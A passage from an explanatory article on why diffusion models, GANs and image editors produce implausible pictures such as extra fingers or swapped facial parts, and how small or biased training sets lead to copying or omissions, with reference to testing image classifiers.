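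exp(−(0.05 − 1)² / 0.02) / exp(−(0.05 + 1)² / 0.02) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

The best estimate is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by their probabilities. For any x this works out as tanh(x / 0.01), so here it is

tanh(5) ≈ 0.9999

Near x = 0 this function has a slope of 100. Suppose the network can manage a slope of only 10, and correctly returns 0 at x = 0. At x = 0.05 it then returns at most

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

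If this is the last step, the finished "picture" is 0.5, which is not a possible picture.

An extra step can help. Suppose the program first halves the noise by moving x halfway to the estimate of 0.5, which gives 0.275. A slope of 10 is then enough for the network to return 1, which is correct. But a value that starts at 0.001 ends up at 0.055 after the same two steps, so extra steps narrow the range of values that go wrong but don't eliminate it. GANs, by contrast, cross the gap between separate clusters in a single pass.

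The slope limit of 10 is invented, but there is reason to expect some limit. At this noise level, x = 0.05 is 9.5 standard deviations from +1 and even further from −1, so training almost never includes such a value and doesn't force the network to be steep there. The model would reach such a value only if its earlier steps were inaccurate.

Aithal and colleagues also tested the explanation on numbers. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then had it generate 100 million more. Some fell between the clusters, where the real data have almost no probability. Fewer did when the researchers used more training data, took more denoising steps or moved two clusters further apart. None did when they replaced the network with the exact mathematical answer, so in this simple case the network's smoothness is clearly the cause.

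With 25 clusters arranged in a grid, the stray points appeared only between nearest neighbours. If photographs behave the same way, an eye should blend with other eyes rather than with a nose. The shape experiment suggests that doubling is a likelier fault. In a map of the network's internal values, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square near the top of its column and those with a square near the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with numbers. But it fits the pictures, which showed squares in two places where a single square could have been.

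### Hands with too many fingers

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a collection showing the hands of 190 people against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing or extra fingers, with up to eight on one hand. The researchers had also expected other failures, such as blurred hands, but did not see them.

These training photographs showed little besides hands, so bad hands can't be due only to hands being small or partly hidden in training images, as people often suggest.

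The researchers manually labelled 130 of the generated pictures and counted 88 with five fingers and 40 with some other number. They don't describe the 130 as a random sample, so we can't conclude that the model got 31% of hands wrong. The model also dates from 2024 and produced pictures of only 128 by 128 pixels, so even an error rate from a random sample would tell us little about current editors.

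Interpolation is harder to establish for hands than for numbers, because nobody can compute the exact answer for photographs and use it instead of the network. The researchers rely mainly on the similarity between a sixth finger and a second square. They also found that the network's estimate of the finished picture tended to keep changing for longer when the hand came out wrong, as it did for the impossible numbers and shapes.

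*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that increasing denoising steps from 25 to 100 reduces counting errors in simple artificial pictures, but often fails to do so for hands. If interpolation works as it did with the single numbers, the extra steps should have helped with hands too. Either the network is far too smooth for a hundred steps to make up for it, or something else also causes wrong finger counts.

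### Good patches, bad wholes

One possible explanation is that the network looks at too small a part of the picture at a time. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would reproduce only its training pictures, so anything new it draws must come from some limit on what the network can learn.

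They studied convolutional networks, which have two such limits. The estimate for each pixel depends only on a window around that pixel, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that such a network can make:

estimate for a pixel = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the centre pixels of all possible patches from the training pictures. The weights w add up to 1, and patches that more closely resemble the noisy picture inside the window get larger weights. As the noise disappears, nearly all the weight goes to a single patch.

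If there are just two training pictures, one all black and the other all white, a perfect model would produce only those two. A model with a window of 3 by 3 pixels can produce a huge number of pictures made of black and white regions, as long as each pixel has the same colour as most of its window. Every window then looks more like one training picture than the other, but the whole picture resembles neither.

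In small pictures of clothes, Kamb and Ganguli's networks also drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. This happens because the window, which is large early in denoising, shrinks to less than about five pixels across in the late steps. Two parts of the picture further apart than that can each develop into a trouser leg, since the estimate for each part doesn't depend on how many legs there already are.

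This theory is unusually well supported for small convolutional networks. Its formula needs no training, only the window sizes, which the researchers measured from the networks. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, the formula predicted the network's pictures with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It also predicted extra legs and arms in the same pictures.

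If a network applies the same rule everywhere and can't tell where in the picture a window is, a patch from any position in the training portraits can appear at any other position, so a nose could take the place of an eye. Kamb and Ganguli compared two networks on portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. The first network's window was at most 17 by 17 pixels, and its faces were less structured. The second network's window could cover the whole portrait, so its estimates could depend on position. The theory predicted the second network's faces better when each patch could come only from the same position in the training portraits.

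The researchers suggest that this happens because eyes, noses and mouths are in similar places in all the portraits. Such a network could replace the woman's left eye with a nose only if patches from around other people's left eyes could add up to a nose, which seems very unlikely. But this protection depends on the portraits being aligned. The second network did not use position in this way on the other datasets, where the positions of objects' parts vary more.

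Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let the estimate at one place depend on distant parts of the picture. Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with 100 pictures from one such network. The median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the model only reproduces training pictures. In the largest group of pictures, attention seemed to turn a patchwork into a coherent object, but other pictures remained incoherent. So attention probably reduces the number of extra limbs, but nobody has shown how many of the remaining errors in large current editors come from local processing.

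### Guidance that overshoots

Guidance can push even a good network's estimates too far. In terms of estimates of the finished picture, the guidance formula becomes

x̂ = (1 − ω) · x̂(no text) + ω · x̂(text)

Suppose that the brightness of a pixel runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Without the description, the network estimates 0.4, and with it, 0.5. At ω = 1 the result is 0.5. At ω = 7.5 it is

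0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.15

This is brighter than white. Later steps may bring it back into range, but they start from an estimate that no photograph could match.

Chung and colleagues make the same argument about the whole picture. They assume the manifold consists of flat pieces. If both estimates lie on the same piece, any point between them does too, but a point beyond them may be off the manifold. In their examples, the picture shifts suddenly in the early steps, with intensely saturated colours.

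Their method, CFG++, changes two things. It uses a scale between 0 and 1, so the combined estimate always lies between the network's two estimates. It also uses the noise estimate made without the description when the program adds noise back after each step. They generated 10,000 pictures at each of five strengths with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, and matched each CFG++ setting to the ordinary guidance scale that gave the most similar pictures. The table shows the FID, where lower is better.

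| Ordinary guidance scale | FID, ordinary guidance | FID, CFG++ at matched strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 13.84 | 12.75 |
| 5.0 | 15.08 | 14.95 |
| 7.5 | 17.71 | 17.47 |
| 9.0 | 20.01 | 19.34 |
| 12.5 | 21.23 | 20.88 |

Stronger guidance made the pictures, as a group, less like real photographs. From the weakest setting to the strongest, FID rose by 7.39 with ordinary guidance and by 8.13 with CFG++, which never overshoots. If overshooting were the main reason for the rise, CFG++ should have avoided most of it. Much of the rise may instead come from a loss of variety, which also raises FID and is a known effect of strong guidance.

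A guidance scale above 1 can't be enough by itself to take the finished picture off the manifold, which is another weakness in the geometric argument. Chung and colleagues point out that ordinary guidance gives the same result as CFG++ if its scale follows a particular schedule from step to step. For the strongest setting of CFG++, their formula gives a scale that never falls below 1.

The researchers also show selected examples in which CFG++ corrected unnatural hands. It is reasonable to think that strong guidance damages some parts, but the researchers did not count how many hands each method got wrong.

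An adversarial search guided by a classifier has a similar problem, since the tester can raise the scale until the classifier fails. As with edits to BigGAN, the tester will probably have to push harder to fool a better classifier.

### How often generated bodies go wrong

Several groups have published benchmarks of anatomical errors since 2025, but their figures are hard to convert into an error rate for ordinary use. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) has one of the larger counts. Annotators marked 27,507 distorted regions, about 4.6 per picture, in 6,025 pictures from more than 20 text-to-image models, including Midjourney and SDXL. But the researchers selected these pictures for a dataset of defects, so the average picture from these models probably has fewer.

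*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) defines a failure rate as the share of generated pictures that an automated judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, marks as failing on anatomy. Each failing picture counts once, so a slightly odd thumb counts as much as a third arm. Faults in ordinary model output included extra or missing fingers and malformed faces. Training a model on pairs of good and deliberately damaged pictures substantially lowered its failure rate on new descriptions. This suggests that at least some of these errors come from how developers train their models and can be avoided.

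Benchmarks also label the same fault differently. *ArtifactLens* (2026) found pictures that one dataset labels "missing hand" and others would label "deformed hand". Some datasets count only extra or missing parts, so they would not count a hand with five badly bent fingers as a fault. *MagicMirror* (2025) counts both a wrong number of fingers and impossible joint angles as deformed hands.

The meaning of "plausibility" also varies between papers. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) has separate categories for wrong counts of small parts, such as fingers, and for wrong anatomy, such as an extra arm. It uses "plausibility" only for faults in physics, materials, identity or text. A face with a nose in place of an eye would count as an anatomy fault, so a model could do well on "plausibility" while drawing many such faces. In the faulty Midjourney pictures that its researchers kept, most of the faults were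 in hands and limbs.

General measures of picture quality don't fill this gap, because *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* found that they correlate only weakly with the rate of counting errors. A model can therefore produce better-looking pictures without getting much better at drawing the right number of fingers.

### How often current editors break things

Pu and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for edits. They collected 900 edits of real photographs, and annotators marked the regions where physical effects should appear, such as a reflection in a window. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions for each edit, and after people reviewed the questions, GPT-5 answered them based on the edited region. The score is the share of answers that matched the correct ones. In a separate study, people compared edits from different models, and their ranking agreed better with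 these scores than with those from a simpler automatic judge.

The table gives the results for short instructions. "Deformation" covers questions about whether rigid objects keep their shape and soft ones bend smoothly.

| Editor | Developer | All questions passed (%) | Deformation questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 66.2 | 64.8 |
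| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 61.1 | 59.7 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Alibaba | 58.3 | 48.7 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Black Forest Labs | 48.9 | 51.8 |

The scores in the table are the share of questions each editor passed, so the share of edits without any physical fault is probably lower. For example, suppose an edit has four questions and the editor has a 67% chance of passing each. It passes all four 20% of the time if the answers are independent, and 67% of the time if they always agree.

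The scores don't measure how often body parts go wrong either. An editor fails a question if it removes a vase but leaves the shadow, or if it makes a metal rod sag like rubber, but neither fault turns an eye into something else. The deformation questions come closest to measuring this because they concern the shapes of objects, but an editor could fail many of them without misplacing an eye.

More explicit instructions raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 48.9% to 63.3% and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 58.3% to 68.0%. So these editors can often draw the right physical effects if the instruction describes them, but leave them out otherwise. This matters for testing because an engineer who asks for hundreds of small changes is unlikely to describe the shadow and reflection for each one.

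*From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) includes newer editors, such as GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-5.0-Pro. Each edit gets an overall score and a score for every item on a checklist of requirements. The researchers looked at 104 single-picture edits that had an overall score of at least 4 and 16 applicable items each. Fifty of these (48%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 58%) still had a severe problem with at least one item.

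This is good evidence that a high overall score can hide a serious fault, as when people gave a damaged picture the right label. It doesn't measure how often editors make anatomical errors, because the requirements vary by task and cover much more than bodies. The researchers also warn that a gap between the overall score and an item's score doesn't prove the editor failed, because the judge may be inconsistent. Three experts checked a random 10% of the cases and corrected faulty checklists, but did not confirm every judgement.

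### Eighteen bad edits in a hundred

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of language, gives a rare figure based on human inspection of a current editor's work. The researchers studied when people and AI models stop using a new word for an object as the object changes. They made 19,176 pictures from 90 objects, some familiar, some combined from two familiar things, and some entirely invented. For the larger changes, they used Gemini-3 Pro Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana Pro, and the older Gemini-2.5 Flash Image. The editor changed a feature of each object, such as its shape, and then changed the result again, up to 20 times.

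The researchers sampled 100 pairs of neighbouring pictures from these sequences and judged 18 of the pairs undesirable. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 27%.

The researchers counted two kinds of fault. In the first, the editor didn't properly make the requested change. The result can still be plausible, as when the editor is asked to remove a dog's tail but leaves it on. In the second, the editor made the change but also altered something else, for example by removing one part of an object and adding a part somewhere else. Parts added without a request are the errors at issue here, but the researchers don't report how many of the 18 were of this kind.

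The 18% may underestimate how often the editors failed, because an automated judge had already rejected many bad attempts, which were then redone. It may also overestimate how often a tester's edits would fail. Each change started from an earlier output of the editor, so faults could build up, and the instructions called for bold distortions, which are much larger changes than slightly narrower eyes. Even filtered edits therefore need checking, but the 18% is not a reliable estimate of how often parts go wrong.

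### Impossible objects on request

Many of the pictures these editors made for Tür and colleagues were meant to be implausible. The instructions were to add extra limbs one after another, remove legs, ears, noses and eyes, or merge things such as a boar and a toaster. An editor that adds a fifth leg to a horse on request has followed its instruction, so the picture shouldn't count as an error. Nobody can tell from the picture alone whether the leg was requested, so a fair benchmark has to keep the instruction with the picture.

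The church generator almost never drew a door in the sky, even when researchers switched on its door units there. But a current editor can draw a horse with five legs if the instruction asks for one. It would probably also draw a nose in place of the smiling woman's left eye if an engineer asked for that. Its training makes ordinary faces likely when the instruction is ordinary, but doesn't rule out implausible ones.

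Tür and colleagues found that familiar objects were the hardest to alter and invented objects the easiest. They suspect that the editor tends to keep the arrangement it has learned for objects that were common in its training data. This supports the idea that an edit will usually not turn eyes into something else, although the paper gives no figures for it.

Requested and unrequested errors are harder to tell apart in an adversarial search. Some searches adjust the numbers that represent the instruction inside the editor and keep whatever makes the classifier fail. Such a search could find numbers that have the same effect as asking for an extra eye, although the engineer asked only for a face that the classifier gets wrong. The editor would then have followed its input correctly but still produced an implausible test picture.

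## What happens when the training set is small?

A generator trained on too few photographs may memorise them and produce little except near copies. These copies are plausible because the photographs were, but edits produce almost nothing new. The generator may instead fit the photographs badly and produce malformed parts. Fixing one failure can make the other worse. For example, stopping training early can prevent copying, but the model may not yet have learned how the parts of a face fit together.

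GANs trained from scratch on few images mostly fit them badly, while diffusion models mostly copy them. *Ambient Diffusion* (2023) cites earlier work in which diffusion models memorised significantly more than GANs, especially with small training sets. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on smaller sets ended up further from their training examples, whereas copying would have brought them closer.

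### How a discriminator overfits

A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's scores, so it goes wrong when those scores stop being informative. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* by training StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. Each run continued until the discriminator had processed 25 million real images, so it processed each portrait about 360 times when training on the full set and 12,500 times when training on a subset of 2,000.

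Early in training, the discriminator's scores for real and generated portraits overlap. It can tell them apart only by general features, such as the shape of an eye, and the generator improves by reproducing those features correctly. After many repeated passes through the training set, the discriminator can recognise individual training portraits instead. Its scores for real and generated portraits diverge, and it starts to score real portraits from outside the training set more like generated ones.

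The generator learns from how the discriminator's score would change if its picture changed slightly. Once the discriminator has overfitted, only a handful of features affect the score, and Karras and colleagues note that the generator is then free to create "otherwise non-sensical images". If the position of the nose is not among those features, nothing in training corrects a nose in an eye socket. The argument that a discriminator would learn to reject such faces therefore holds only if the training set is large enough to prevent overfitting.

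The FID starts to rise, which means the images are getting worse, when the discriminator's scores for real and generated images no longer overlap enough. This happens earlier with fewer portraits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) lists an FID for StyleGAN2 of 49.68 with 5,000 portraits and 100.16 with 1,000. Karras and colleagues judged that image quality and variety were generally poor with fewer than 30,000.

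### Altering what the discriminator sees

The usual remedy for a small training set is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures, such as rotated or recoloured ones. A GAN trained this way learns to generate the alterations too. Karras and colleagues instead altered every picture, real or generated, just before it reached the discriminator. Their main experiments used 12 kinds of alteration, each applied with the same probability p. Even at p = 0.2, only about 7% of pictures reach the discriminator unaltered (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), which makes them much harder for the discriminator to memorise.

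The program adjusts p during training, which is why the method is called adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). It measures the share of training portraits that get a positive score, meaning that the discriminator classifies them as real. The program increases p if this share rises above 80% and reduces it if the share falls below 80%.

ADA lowered the FID from 49.68 to 10.96 with 5,000 training portraits and from 100.16 to 21.29 with 1,000. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) lists a reported FID of 4.30 for an ADA model trained on all 70,000. So ADA removed most, but not all, of the increase in FID caused by the smaller training sets.

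The figure for 1,000 portraits is hard to interpret because, at this size, FID can't distinguish a generator that has learned how faces vary from one that has memorised its training portraits. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only repeats those 1,000 portraits, and that FID matched ADA's.

Full bodies may need more pictures than faces. *StyleGAN-Human* (2022) reports that increasing the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 pictures of people lowered the FID by about 40%, and that the gains levelled off at around 40,000. With fewer pictures than that, ADA helped but could not fully make up for the missing data.

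### How augmentations leak

An alteration leaks if the generator learns to draw it. Suppose the program turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, and does so with probability p. If all the portraits were upright to begin with, the share that reaches the discriminator upright is

1 − p + p/4

At p = 0.8, 40% of the real faces are upright after the random rotation, and 20% point in each of the other three directions. If a generator drew every face upside down, 40% of its faces would be upside down after the same rotation, so the discriminator could distinguish them from the real ones. At p = 1, each direction has 25% whichever way the generator draws its faces, so training doesn't push it to draw them upright.

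In the experiments, the faces always came out upright when p was below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues recommend keeping it below 0.8. But with 2,000 portraits, ADA raised p almost to 1 by the end of training, and the FID started getting worse once p passed 0.5. So the tester with the smallest training set, who needs augmentation most, is also the most likely to see leaks.

These leaks turn, shift or recolour the whole picture, so they don't put a nose in place of an eye. They can still change a label, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Some deliberate alterations carry a similar risk. Karras and colleagues found that adding mirror images to the training set helped ordinary StyleGAN2 almost as much as doubling the number of photographs. Mirroring is harmless for portraits, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side.

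### When diffusion models copy

A diffusion model has no discriminator to overfit, but it can still memorize its training pictures. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested how many photographs it takes to prevent this. They removed near duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, reduced the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, and trained two networks on separate sets of the same size. Then they gave both networks the same starting noise and compared the faces they generated.

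When trained on 1 to 100 photographs, each network produced near copies of its training faces. With 1,000, the faces still resembled a training photograph but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled any photograph in either training set. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned something general, because they should have produced different faces if the result depended on which people were in the training set.

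Agreement between two networks isn't evidence that what they learned is correct, because both can have the same fault, such as drawing a sixth finger. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also distinguish agreement from correctness, and define generalisation only as the absence of overfitting. The agreement wasn't complete either, because in one of their examples the two networks produced different faces from the same noise.

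The number of photographs needed depends on the network, the size of the pictures and what they show. A network with about a tenth as many weights already matched its twin when trained on 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Larger pictures required more examples, but the number of examples grew more slowly than the number of pixels.

When trained on 100 bedroom photographs, the model generated rooms patched together from pieces of different photographs. Copying pieces instead of whole pictures doesn't guarantee a plausible result, because realistic pieces can form an implausible whole, as in Kamb and Ganguli's three-legged trousers.

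Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found a similar change on faces in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They measured how closely each generated face matched its nearest training photograph, and compared this with how closely the training photographs matched each other. With 300 training photographs, most generated faces were extremely close to a training face. With 3,000, obvious copies were uncommon, and with all 30,000, the generated faces were no closer to the photographs than the photographs were to each other.

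An image generator trained on a large set can still copy some of its training images. Somepalli and colleagues found substantial copying from the training data in about 170 of 9,000 Stable Diffusion pictures, even though they searched less than 1% of that data. The training photographs that were matched most closely appeared an average of 34 times in the searched portion, compared with about 12 times for a random photograph.

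### Stopping before the copies appear

Copying also depends on how long training lasts. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces, in greyscale and only 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The networks needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the set. Copies began to appear after roughly

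300 × number of training faces

steps. With 3,000 faces, that gives 900,000 steps, so a developer could stop anywhere between 100,000 and 900,000 and get good faces without copies. With about 330 faces, the two times coincide and there is no safe period. These numbers apply to one network and very small pictures, but the rule explains why a few thousand images can be enough in one experiment and too few in another.

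It also helps explain results for larger networks. Bonnaire and colleagues found that networks twice as wide reached both points in half the time. A wider network can therefore memorise a larger set in a fixed training time. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports this pattern for small photographs and images of churches, where larger models still copied at training set sizes at which smaller models had stopped.

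*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical settings, the training set is so large that memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training budget would allow. That may be true of models trained on internet collections, but a tester with 2,000 images can't assume this.

Stopping training early may not ensure that a model puts parts in the right places. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, studied diffusion models trained on artificial data built by layered rules, in which small pieces combine into larger ones. With training sets of moderate size, the models learned only the lowest levels of the rules before they began to memorise. If faces work the same way, a model might learn what an eye looks like, then start copying training images before it has learned where eyes go. Stopping training at that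 point would leave a generator that makes convincing parts but can misplace them. I don't know of an experiment that has tested this on faces by counting their parts.

In simple settings, researchers can predict when copying takes over. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compares the training loss of a model that memorises with that of one that generalises, and uses the point where the two losses cross to predict the network size at which copying takes over. But *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that earlier work left open when this happens for more powerful models on complex datasets. A tester therefore can't look up how many training images are enough to avoid copying.

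### Fine-tuning a pretrained generator

A developer with few images can take a generator already trained on a large collection and continue training it on the new images. Karras and colleagues compared this approach, starting from a generator trained on FFHQ portraits, with training from scratch on five small datasets. They measured the results with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is similar to FID but more reliable for small sets. The table gives KID times 1,000, where lower is better.

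| Training images | Number | From scratch | From scratch, with ADA | Pretrained | Pretrained, with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 | 3.16 | 0.81 |
| Breast-cancer tissue | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 | 18.07 | 3.36 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 9.62 | 1.16 | 4.63 | 1.40 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Without ADA, pretraining on portraits helped in every case, even for tissue. With ADA, it still helped for faces from artworks, which have the same parts in the same arrangement as portraits, but not for tissue or dogs. In further experiments, Karras and colleagues found that the variety of the original collection seemed to matter more than how similar the subjects were. For example, a generator pretrained on varied pictures of dogs was as good a start for human faces as one pretrained on celebrity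 portraits.

A pretrained GAN adapted to only ten images tends to copy them. *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence* (2021) describes adapting an FFHQ generator to ten paintings, where the discriminator can memorise the paintings and force the generator to reproduce them. A GAN trained from scratch usually doesn't copy its training images. The pretrained generator may do so because it can already draw faces well enough to make a good copy.

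To prevent the copying, the researchers added a penalty that ties the new generator to the original one, so that the same latent code gives corresponding pictures in both. The code for the smiling woman should then give a painted face that corresponds to hers. The new generator can reuse the face layout that the original learned from 70,000 portraits and take only the style from the paintings, but this doesn't help with objects the original never learned to draw.

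In *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few pictures of one object or person and saw two failures in the same training run. At first the generated pictures came to resemble the subject, but then noisy patterns appeared and the resemblance fell. With more training the noise disappeared, but by then the model could produce only near copies of its training pictures. When the researchers used more training pictures, the noise came later and was milder.

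They think this happens because fine-tuning narrows the range of pictures the model can handle. In one test, they added extra noise to a small region of a picture that was already slightly noisy. The original model removed the added noise, but the fine-tuned model left visible damage. In another, they gave the models a uniform picture with no noise, which a good denoiser should leave alone. The original model barely changed it, while models fine-tuned on one or five pictures turned it into something close to a training picture.

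Wu and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly varying the model's weights during fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned on five portraits of one person, the average similarity to the portraits rose from 0.642 to 0.696, but the measure of variety rose only from 0.511 to 0.515. In a study with 101 people, 71% preferred the quality of typical pictures made with this method, but only about half thought they showed the subject more faithfully. So the method mainly reduced the noise and did little to restore the variety of faces.

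*Ambient Diffusion* fine-tunes a model on damaged pictures to prevent the copying, so that the model never receives a complete original to memorise. The researchers saw no near-identical copies afterwards, but heavier damage lowered the quality of the results.

### Testing a classifier with a few thousand images

Training sets in specialised fields are often close to the sizes at which these failures occur. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), 34% of the maps generated by a smaller network were new when it was trained on 512 cosmological maps, and all of them were new when it was trained on 1,024. For a larger network, the share rose from 17% to 84%. The researchers trained for a fixed number of steps, so the networks processed each map in the smaller set more often. With a different training time, the rise would have occurred at a different training set size. For medical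 images, *Medical Imaging Complexity and its Effects on GAN Performance* (Cagas, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that GANs generally did better with more training images and worse with more complex ones.

The number of files can also overstate how much distinct material a generator can learn from. The 1,944 tissue images in the table are partly overlapping crops of 162 originals.

Suppose an engineer has 2,000 images and a generator that has memorised them all, and she draws 2,000 test pictures from it. If each copy is equally likely, the expected number of different pictures is

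2,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 1,264

If she draws 10,000 pictures, she gets about 1,987 different ones. People would find them all plausible, so she might report 10,000 successful tests even though she has tested fewer than 2,000 cases.

Those cases may also be the easiest for the classifier. If it was trained on the same 2,000 images, the engineer is testing it on pictures whose labels it has already learned. She could train the generator on images that the classifier never used, but splitting so small a set would leave both networks with less to learn from.

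Small edits to a memorised picture don't solve the problem if the generator has learned only the copies, not how real images vary. Larger edits may move away from the copies but land in the gaps between them, where pictures can be malformed. An adversarial search is more likely than random draws to find these gaps, so the same generator may give an engineer near copies from random edits and malformed pictures from the search.

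To look for copying, she can check whether generated pictures are closer to the training images than those images are to each other, as Somepalli and colleagues did. She should do this before editing, because an edited photograph will resemble the original.

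## What happens when the training set is biased?

A generator learns which pictures are common in its training set, not which pictures are possible. If some combinations of features are much rarer or more common there than in the world, the generator may fail to draw something real because the training set rarely shows it, or add something false because the training set usually shows it.

The church generator almost never drew a door in a tree, which suggests that it had learned what is possible. But tree houses have doors, so a tester who wanted a picture of a tree house would count the same result as an error.

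GAN training can't tell these cases apart. *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that, for a given generator, the best possible discriminator gives a picture x the score

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_data(x) and p_gen(x) are the probability densities of x among training pictures and generated pictures. If the generator draws something that never occurs in the training data, the discriminator gives it a score of 0. Portraits with a nose in an eye socket don't occur because faces don't grow that way, while portraits with an eyepatch may be missing only because the photographers never met anyone who wore one. If eyepatches are missing too, training discourages both equally.

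### Objects that generators leave out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured which objects generators leave out. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training pictures, and compared the average area covered by each of 336 kinds of object in the two sets. They measured area rather than number, so one large person can count as much as ten small ones.

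In pictures from a Progressive GAN trained on churches, people, cars and fences covered less area than in the training photographs. To compare three bedroom generators, Bau and colleagues applied the formula behind the FID to the areas:

distance = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

The μ terms are the average areas in generated and training pictures, and the Σ terms describe how the areas vary together. The distance was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for a Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart, so even StyleGAN's objects differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain. StyleGAN's pictures had about the right amount of bed and curtain but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

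A low area for people could also mean that the generator draws them too badly for the segmentation network to detect. To check this, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing people and searched for values in a middle layer that would make the later layers reproduce each one. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce an object, the whole generator can't either. The search was more than 99% accurate on generated pictures, but on photographs of churches it reproduced the scene without the large human figures.

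The search favoured values close to those that a latent code produces. A freer search might have drawn the people, just as Abdal's search made a face generator draw cars. The finding still matters for testing, because a church without visitors is plausible and someone who checks the pictures one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Rarity in the training set doesn't fully explain the omissions. The generator left out people even though they were more common than fountains in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues don't identify the reason, but the result means that a generator can add its own bias to the bias in its data.

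They also found an example of the opposite error. When they used a bedroom generator to reproduce a photograph of a dining room, a table with a white tablecloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. This is similar to an eye turning into a nose, since the table became an object that was common in the training set. However, the generator had never learned dining rooms, and the error didn't come from editing a bedroom.

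Newer generators leave things out too. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real photographs with pictures generated from their captions by four text-to-image diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The researchers used another network to measure how strongly 32,000 visual concepts appeared in each set. They scored each concept from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning it was equally strong in both sets and lower scores meaning it was weaker in the generated pictures. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents scored below 0.1, while palm trees and wood textures scored above 0.9. These models are several years old, so the particular objects may differ in current ones.

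### Tumours that appear and disappear

A biased training set can also change the label of a picture. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by training networks to translate one type of MRI brain scan, called FLAIR, into another, called T1. Both types can show the same slice of a brain, so a correct translation shows a tumour if and only if the original does.

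They started with 1,700 slices from a synthetic dataset, half with tumours and half without, and kept 300 for testing. They trained 33 networks, one for each combination of three methods and 11 shares of tumour slices in the T1 training set, from 0% to 100%.

One method was CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired pictures. A discriminator compares the translated scans with real T1 scans, and a second generator translates them back. A penalty on the difference between the original and the result of this round trip is supposed to preserve the content. For CycleGAN, the FLAIR training set always contained 50% tumours. If a share s of the T1 training scans have tumours, then matching them exactly means that at least

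|s − 0.5|

of all the slices must gain or lose a tumour in translation. At s = 0, every tumour has to disappear. At s = 0.8, at least 30% of all slices have to gain one, which is 60% of the healthy slices. The round-trip penalty doesn't prevent this, because the network can hide information about the original in the translated scan and use it to translate back.

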